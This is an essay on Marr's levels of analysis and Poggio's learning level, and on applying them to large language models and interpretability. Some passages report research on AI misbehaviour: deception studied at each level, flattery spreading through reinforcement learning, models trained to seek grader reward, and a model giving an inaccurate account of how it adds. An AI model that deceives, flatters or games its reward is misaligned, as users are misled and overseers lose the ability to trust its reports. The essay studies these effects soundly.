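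The reply works against a complaint about the number of levels, but less well against Leibo. When Marr merged two of the original four levels into one, every level still described the same system in operation. Suppose an engineer trains a network and copies its weights into a second machine of the same design. The two machines perform the same computation, by the same algorithm, in the same kind of hardware, but only the first has learned anything. An account of learning describes how a system came to be as it is, whereas Marr's levels describe what it is doing now. Both are worth knowing, but Poggio's list combines these two kinds of description, which Nishihara's table separates.

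Nishihara's arrangement also accommodates nearly everything Poggio wanted. The estimate about viewpoints comes from the mathematics of learning and bears on the theory of vision, so it connects the tops of the two columns. The table leaves out Poggio's claim that learning is more fundamental, which he supported only with the suggestion about depth.

Poggio later found a better answer on evolution. In the Brain Inspired interview, he acknowledged that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had analysed evolution as a learning process, but he suspected that "the truth may be maybe a bit deeper". A learner searches one set of possible solutions, such as all the settings of a given network, while evolution may change the set itself by producing a new architecture. Poggio imagined evolution producing an escape reflex fixed in the genes, then a flexible association that a one-layer network could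 learn, then networks of several layers, and then new ways to learn, such as by trial and reward. Leibo could still answer that a search through architectures is a learning problem on a larger scale, and his point about complete descriptions stands.

### From distraction to natural phenomenon

In 2012 Poggio based his learning level on statistical learning theory, which studies how well a system trained on a sample will perform on new cases. He dismissed deep learning networks as "likely to be just a distraction despite their current popularity". He gave the same reason Marr had given in 1975, that a neural-net theory leaves open which functions the net should carry out and why, and is worthless unless it is closely tied to real brain anatomy and makes surprising predictions. This dismissal fits badly with the rest of his essay, because a deep network that recognises objects is a good example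 of a machine that people can train without knowing its algorithm.

A few months later a deep network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. "I was a skeptic", Poggio told Brain Inspired, and he admitted that he had been wrong. He said shallow networks had worked as well as deep ones until about 2008 or 2010. He had also doubted that neurons could carry out backpropagation, the standard method of training deep networks, which adjusts each connection according to how much it contributed to an error. He still thinks he was right about the biology, but regrets that this doubt kept him from using the method in machines. He preferred to have a theory before applying a technique, and his theory at the time gave no reason to use deep networks.

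Poggio's views changed gradually. In *Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016), he and colleagues including Hrushikesh Mhaskar conjectured that deep networks do well on image classification partly because the task is built from simpler ones. Yet in *From Associative Memories to Deep Networks* (2021), he still described deep networks as "an incremental improvement" on associative memories some fifty years old, and recommended a more sober view of the networks' promise.

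In the preface of the same year, Poggio wrote that he did not believe the levels framework "strictly applies to the brain". He thought the levels were necessary but rejected the idea that they were independent. Neuroscientists had found that the activity of units in trained networks could be fitted to the activity of neurons in the visual cortex, which he thought was encouraging but far from enough. A model of the cortex would have to specify where the weights are and how synapses change them. Work at the computational level alone could not settle these questions, so Poggio again called for studying all the levels at once.

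By 2026 Poggio was treating deep learning itself as the thing to explain. His draft book, *Thirty Brief Lectures on Foundations of Deep Learning* (Poggio, 2026), calls it a "natural phenomenon that demands explanation". *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence* (Poggio and Gabrieli, 2026) compares the state of AI today to that of electricity somewhere between Alessandro Volta's battery of 1800 and James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism of 1864. In those decades people built motors and generators without really knowing what electricity was. Radio and radar came later and depended on Maxwell's theory.

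Poggio warns against taking the comparison too literally. He expects a few principles, like the double helix in biology, rather than four equations. He also told Brain Inspired that he has no good argument that theory will matter for AI as it did for electricity, and compared his position to Pascal's wager.

In 2012, Poggio gave some weight to the view that knowing how to train a system could count as an explanation. He compares today's engineers, who know how to train very capable systems, to Volta's successors, who had the battery but no theory. He now wants the learning level to include an account of why training works, which belongs in the top cell of Nishihara's column for learning.

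### Functions made of small parts

Poggio's main candidate for that account is compositional sparsity, the property of a function that can be built from simple functions, each depending on only a few variables. For example, one can compute the product of eight numbers by multiplying them in four pairs, multiplying the results in two pairs, and multiplying the last two results. Each of these seven multiplications has only two inputs.

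The property matters because of what mathematicians call the curse of dimensionality. Poggio (2026), in *A Perspective*, gives the number of adjustable parameters N needed to approximate a function with error ε:

- for a general function of n inputs, N grows as ε^(−n/s)
- for a function made of parts with at most k inputs each, N grows as ε^(−k/s), if the network has the same structure as the function.

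Here s measures how smooth the functions are. A small image of 32 by 32 pixels has about 1,000 inputs. With n = 1,000, an error of 0.1 and s = 1, the general formula gives 10¹⁰⁰⁰ parameters, while the universe has about 10⁸⁰ protons. With k = 2, the other formula gives 100 parameters for each part. A tree that combines 1,000 inputs in pairs has 999 parts, so the total is about 100,000. The real number would be higher, because errors in one part carry over into the next, but the exponent no longer contains n. Poggio uses this result to answer his old puzzle about why the cortex, or a good network, should have many layers.

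In *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, Poggio (2025) also argues that compositional sparsity is very common. The paper, which lists the language model GPT-5 as co-author, starts from the Turing machine, an idealised computer that changes one symbol at a time. Each step depends on only a few symbols, so the computation can be redrawn as a circuit of tiny functions with at most three inputs each. If the computation takes a manageable number of steps, the circuit has a manageable size. Every function that a computer can evaluate efficiently is therefore compositionally sparse.

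*Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) calls the idea intriguing but offers a counterexample, the path of a mass under the gravity of many others, which depends on all of them. The example is weaker than it looks, since a computer can add up the attractions pair by pair and advance the bodies in short steps. The difficulty is in long forecasts of chaotic motion. Poggio makes the same exception for the weather, where measurements would have to become exponentially more precise to keep the forecast equally good.

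A more serious difficulty is that the theorem is about which networks exist, while the learning level is about which ones a learner can find. *Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025), which Poggio co-wrote, acknowledges this and cites a 1986 result by Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali. They showed that if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as cryptographers assume, then no efficient method can learn every small circuit from examples of its inputs and outputs. Ciphers and programs that recognise faces are all compositionally sparse, so compositional sparsity alone can't explain why networks learn to recognise faces but don't learn to break ciphers.

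Poggio and his colleagues suggest two other things that could make the difference. One is the form of the training data. A learner that sees the inputs and outputs of each small part can learn the parts separately, and Danhofer and colleagues think that text often provides such intermediate steps, because a language model learns to predict one word at a time. The other is genericity, the assumption that the functions worth learning don't depend on a special choice of origin for their inputs. Such functions should contain simple components that give gradual training methods a direction to follow. Poggio and Gabrieli call genericity a conjecture, and a chapter of the draft book is titled "More on Genericity Conjecture", although in the book's prologue Poggio calls both principles "logical inevitabilities".

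Poggio draws a testable prediction from compositional sparsity. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain feed-forward layers in which large tables of weights connect the units. He predicts that engineers can delete most of these weights, with little retraining and little loss of accuracy, until each row or column keeps a number proportional to k, however wide the layer is. If 40 weights remained in each row of 4,000, for instance, 99% would be gone. He mentions evidence that engineers can prune some models this far. The prediction tests whether training leaves the sparse structure visible in the weights. Its failure would not refute the theorem, because a dense network can compute a sparse function, and Poggio notes that training often needs dense networks to find the sparse solution.

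Poggio told the host of Brain Inspired that, among the levels, compositional sparsity probably belongs "in the theory of learning", which he agreed was a broad category. It plays a similar role to continuity in stereo vision, because it rules out most of the functions that would fit the data. Marr and Poggio could check continuity by looking at surfaces, but compositional sparsity comes from a theorem about computers, and whether it holds for brains is unknown. Poggio thinks it is plausible for language and mathematics, but less so for emotions, drives and the older parts of the brain. He said he knew of no evidence from any species that brains use it.

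## Using the levels to understand AI systems

In 2012 Poggio argued that people could train a machine without knowing which algorithm it ends up with. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are machines of this kind. Engineers train a network with billions of weights on text, and nobody writes instructions for translating a letter or adding two numbers. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, point out that psychologists have long had the same difficulty with the human mind, whose algorithms they also have to work out. They use Marr's three levels to organise the methods from psychology that might carry over to language models.

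| Level | What a researcher asks about a language model | Examples of methods |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the model solve, and what is the ideal solution? | Predicting behaviour from the training objective; checking answers against the rules of probability |
| Algorithmic | What representations and processes approximate that solution? | Studying systematic errors, similarity judgements and word associations |
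| Implementational | How do the network's units and weights realise them? | Recording the activity of units, then changing it to see what happens |

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) use deception to show how the questions differ between levels. At the computational level, a researcher asks what counts as lying for an AI system and what function the lying serves. At the algorithmic level, the researcher asks how the model represents the truth and combines it with an intention to deceive. At the implementational level, the researcher asks whether these representations are located in particular parts of the network or spread throughout it. They found that most earlier research had concentrated on implementation, while the computational level "remains relatively underexplored".

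AI researchers often treat the computational level as a description of behaviour, though. He and colleagues label it "computation/behavior", and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing whether AI systems are conscious, equates it with the mapping from inputs to outputs. Marr insisted in 1976 on replacing behaviour with computation. For example, a finding that a model deceives users in 2% of conversations would describe its behaviour, but a computational theory would also have to explain what the deception achieves.

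### From the training objective to behaviour

Ku and colleagues start from a language model's training objective, which is what people know best about the model because humans wrote it. For most of its training, a model learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in text from the internet. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compares reasoning from this objective to explaining an animal by the problems it evolved to solve. Clark's nutcrackers, which live on thousands of seeds they have buried, remember places better than scrub jays, which depend much less on buried food.

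What next-word prediction should lead to follows from Bayes' rule:

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

The last term is how common the answer is as a piece of text, and the term before it is how well the answer fits the question. When someone asks how many letters are in a list, only one number fits, so a perfect counter could ignore how common each number is, but an imperfect one can't. As an invented example, suppose the right count is 29 and the model's processing of the list favours 29 over 30 by three to one, but 30 is ten times as common in text. The model would then favour 30 over 29 by ten to three.

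GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, made this kind of mistake. Ku and colleagues report that it counted letters with 97% accuracy when the answer was 30 and 17% when the answer was 29. It also did better on common tasks than on rare ones of the same difficulty. For example, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places is over 100 times as common online as one that shifts by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the 13-place cipher, but from the 12-place cipher it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is wrong but fluent, as one would expect from a system that favours probable text.

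*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found the same effect in o1, a later OpenAI model than GPT-4 that was trained to work through problems in steps before answering. Its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It did much better than earlier models on rare tasks, so differences between rare and common tasks were harder to find. It sorted words into reverse alphabetical order about as well as into alphabetical order, except when every word on the list began with the letter i. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, against 100% for first letters, but used far more tokens, the units of text a model produces. A capable model's sensitivity to probability may therefore appear in the number of tokens it uses before it appears in its errors.

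*A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (2026) reports a test of GPT-5 that fits this pattern. The researchers gave the model short programs in a standard form and in an alternate form that departs from usual expectations, with 1,681 combinations of input values. GPT-5 needed more tokens for the alternate form and was less accurate on it, and a larger token allowance didn't close the gap. The researchers attribute this to assumptions the model learned in training. This evidence is weaker than the cipher results, because an unusual notation may also take more work to interpret even if a model has seen it often.

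### Is the objective the function?

These results show that the training objective helps to predict behaviour. Ku and colleagues go further and treat the objective as the function that a computational theory should start from. This is difficult partly because a current model has several objectives. After learning to predict text, it is trained on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. In 2023 McCoy and colleagues left these later phases out of their analysis because they were much shorter and probably did less to shape the model. After testing o1, they concluded that a complete analysis must consider every kind of optimisation a model has undergone.

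That makes the theory harder to test. McCoy and colleagues attribute o1's high scores to its training in reasoning and its remaining weaknesses to next-word prediction. Without a way to weigh the two objectives, this explanation would fit almost any score. The prediction about direction could still turn out to be wrong, however. Neither objective gives a reason to expect models to do better on rare answers than on common ones, so if they consistently did, that would count against the theory.

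Training can also produce behaviour that no objective asks for. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how reinforcement learning spreads traits that the reward doesn't target. Their mathematics leads to the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form,

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z records whether an answer has the trait, w is how strongly training favours the answer, and bars mark averages. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, half of which flatter the user, and the reward depends only on being correct. If 30 of the flattering answers are correct and only 20 of the others, the covariance is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5. Training that favoured answers in exact proportion to reward would raise the share of flattering answers from 50% to 60%, though nobody rewarded flattery. Soubki and colleagues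 found that estimates from their equation closely tracked the changes in models trained with a standard method.

A model trained on a reward also does not necessarily come to pursue it. In July 2026 a team from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research taught versions of OpenAI's o3 that their grader rewarded one thing while their users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the reinforcement learning were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. If both results hold, whether a model seeks reward depends on details of the model and its training that the objective does not specify.

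Marr worked out a cash register's function from what shoppers expect of a bill, without needing to know how the manufacturer had tested the machine. By that standard, a training objective is mostly evidence about how a model came to behave as it does, which belongs to Poggio's learning level. McCoy and colleagues come close to recognising this when they call a model that does mathematics a "statistical next-word prediction system being used to solve math problems". The first half of that phrase describes the model's history, and the second half describes the computation it performs for a user.

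### How networks add

Addition is a good test of the algorithmic level because everyone agrees on its computational theory, so the only question is how a network reaches the answer to a sum such as 36 + 59. Ku and colleagues recommend inferring algorithms from behaviour, especially from patterns of error, as psychologists do. But the right answer alone reveals little about the method. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to commentaries on language models and linguistics, describes critics who use Marr's levels to argue similarly that even if a model matches people's language behaviour, it may process sentences by a different algorithm.

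Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the company Anthropic, adds in a way that few people would guess. Researchers traced its features, patterns of internal activity that they can interpret, as it worked out 36 + 59. It uses two routes at once:

1. One route estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92".
2. The other route works out the last digit. A feature that responds to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 leads to a feature for "the sum ends in 5".
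3. The model combines the two results. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. The tracing found no sign of this procedure. The model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but it learned to do them through a separate adjustment of its weights. Its description of its algorithm is therefore poor evidence of the algorithm it uses.

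The feature for 6 and 9 also works outside arithmetic exercises. The journal *Polymer* first appeared in 1960, and in a reference to its volume 36, the feature helps the model predict the year of publication, since 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. An experiment like this is much better evidence that a model uses an algorithm than a correct answer is, because it shows that changing one step changes the result as expected under that algorithm.

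Different networks can also learn to add by different algorithms. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues trained small networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so that 10 + 5 = 3. The networks placed the numbers around a circle. Some then used what the researchers called the Clock algorithm, which adds the two angles by means of formulas such as

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.

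Other networks used the Pizza algorithm, which finds the midpoint between the two numbers and reads the answer from the line through that midpoint and the centre. On a clock face, 10 and 5 are at 300° and 150°, so their midpoint lies in the direction of 225°. The midpoint of 1 and 2 lies at 45°, on the opposite side of the centre but on the same line, and both pairs add up to 3. When two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and gives only a weak signal. The Clock algorithm doesn't have this weakness, so a researcher can tell the two kinds of network apart by how the strength of their answers varies. Ku and colleagues hope to infer algorithms from behaviour, which is reasonable in a case like this, where someone has already worked out how each candidate algorithm would behave.

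### Where the algorithm ends and the hardware begins

Ku and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between the algorithmic and implementational levels is less clear in neural networks. A programmer can read an ordinary computer's program without looking at the chip, but a network has no separate program. Its weights determine which steps it carries out, and they are also the connections between its parts.

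Researchers disagree about which level their own methods belong to, which shows the blurring. Ku and colleagues put circuits, the groups of units that together produce a behaviour, at the implementational level. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, treat the search for circuits as a way to find algorithms. The two papers also disagree about sparse autoencoders, which extract features from a network's activity. Ku and colleagues hold that these reveal the implementation, while Davies and Khakzar hold that they reveal representations, which Marr put at the algorithmic level.

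Some of this confusion arises because Marr, in *Vision*, merged two of the original four levels, mechanisms and hardware. A network's units and weights are mechanisms, as adders are, and the chips that run it are hardware. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, considered going back to four levels, but they would have split the algorithmic level rather than the implementational one. *From cacophony to hierarchy* divides the implementational level into three, arguing that Marr lumped together a system's causal structure, the functions of a living body and the body's interaction with its surroundings.

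Researchers can still distinguish an algorithm from the network that carries it out by asking whether a network with different weights could follow the same steps. Many networks with different weights could follow the Clock algorithm, so a description of that algorithm isn't a description of any one set of weights. This test would work even if each neuron had a single job. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who judged that about 90% of the neurons he examined in the language model Qwen3-32B had one main job. If Cammarata is right, researchers could identify a network's algorithm more easily than they had expected, but a different neuron could still do the same job in another network.

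The distinction between the computational and algorithmic levels also causes problems. Psycholinguists often predict how hard a word is to process from its surprisal, −log P(word | context), which looks like a purely computational quantity. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) objects that researchers take the probability from a particular language model, often the one that best fits human data, and so commit themselves to an algorithm without examining it. The paper cites Poggio's 2012 essay as a reason not to separate the levels too strictly. But its objection depends on separating them, because without the distinction there would be no unexamined commitment to an algorithm.

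### Whether a network has one algorithm

The Clock and Pizza networks fit Marr's framework, which always allowed several algorithms for one computation. A single network that fits two accounts is a harder case. Suppose a network has two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its first unit turns on if at least one input is 1, and its second turns on if both are. Its output is on when the first unit is on and the second is off. One researcher might say that the network computes "either" and "both" and turns its output on when "either" is true and "both" is false. Another might say that it counts the ones and checks whether the count is exactly one. Both accounts are right for every possible input.

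Researchers try to decide such cases by intervening on the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a formal version of this called causal abstraction, which matches parts of a network to parts of a simpler symbolic model. In the tiny network, a researcher could force the second unit on while holding the first off. The account in terms of "either" and "both" correctly predicts that the output stays off. The counting account predicts nothing, because no count is at least two but less than one.

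The intervention supports the first account, but only in a state that the network never enters by itself. The two accounts predict ordinary behaviour equally well. The choice between them matters more to an engineer who plans to modify the network, since modifications can produce new states. So whether there is one correct account depends partly on which interventions it has to cover.

In large models, the more common problem is an incomplete account. A researcher who found only the first of Claude 3.5 Haiku's two routes might conclude that it adds by estimating, and one who found only the second might conclude that it looks up digits. Both would be partly right. Zhong and colleagues also found small networks that ran several algorithms in parallel. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), which sorts explanations of these models by Marr's levels, concludes that current methods are far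 from explaining all of the models' behaviours and capabilities. Two accounts of a large model that seem to conflict may therefore each cover a different part of it.

### Explaining the network or its training

Hamrick and Mohamed apply the levels to training methods. One of their examples is DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games. At the computational level, its goal is to choose actions that maximise the score. At the algorithmic level, it uses Q-learning, which adjusts the estimated value of each action towards the reward received plus the estimated value of the best next action. The implementational level includes the design of the network and the memory of past moves it learns from.

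This analysis clarifies arguments about design. Critics complained that DQN doesn't really know what a paddle is in the game Breakout. Hamrick and Mohamed point out that this could mean either that the goal should have included discovering objects or that the type of network was badly suited to representing them. But their analysis covers only choices made before training began, so it can't show whether a particular trained network represents the paddle.

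Davies and Khakzar make a similar objection. They call such analyses useful but "orthogonal" to what a trained network represents and which algorithms it has learned. They admit that until recently, anyone who applied Marr's levels to the network itself could say only that its representations were lists of numbers and its algorithm was the whole calculation from input to output. They think interpretability research now makes a more informative description possible. The tracing of Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition, published after their paper, is a good example of such a description.

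Explanations in terms of training have also advanced. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to support the hypothesis that more varied training makes one such trait, reward-seeking, more likely. In an invented example, a model trains on 100 kinds of task, each with its own trick. A given trick earns reward on only one kind of task, but a habit of working out what the grader rewards can earn reward on all 100, so training strengthens that habit far more often, even if it was rare at first.

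Poggio suggested that a description of how a system learns may be deeper than a description of what it has learned. That idea fits this work well, because one principle of learning could apply to many models. But a theory of learning still needs facts about the network. In the flattery example, the Price equation gives the rise from 50% to 60% only because flattering answers were correct more often, and it doesn't explain why they were. One internal process might produce both the flattery and the careful work, but a researcher would have to look inside the network to find out.

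*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) proposes a vocabulary that would connect the two kinds of explanation. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside a model that influences what the model does, and that gains or loses influence during training. Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition shows why the definition needs both parts. The model's training explains why it describes the school method when asked how it adds, but only the tracing revealed that it uses a different one.
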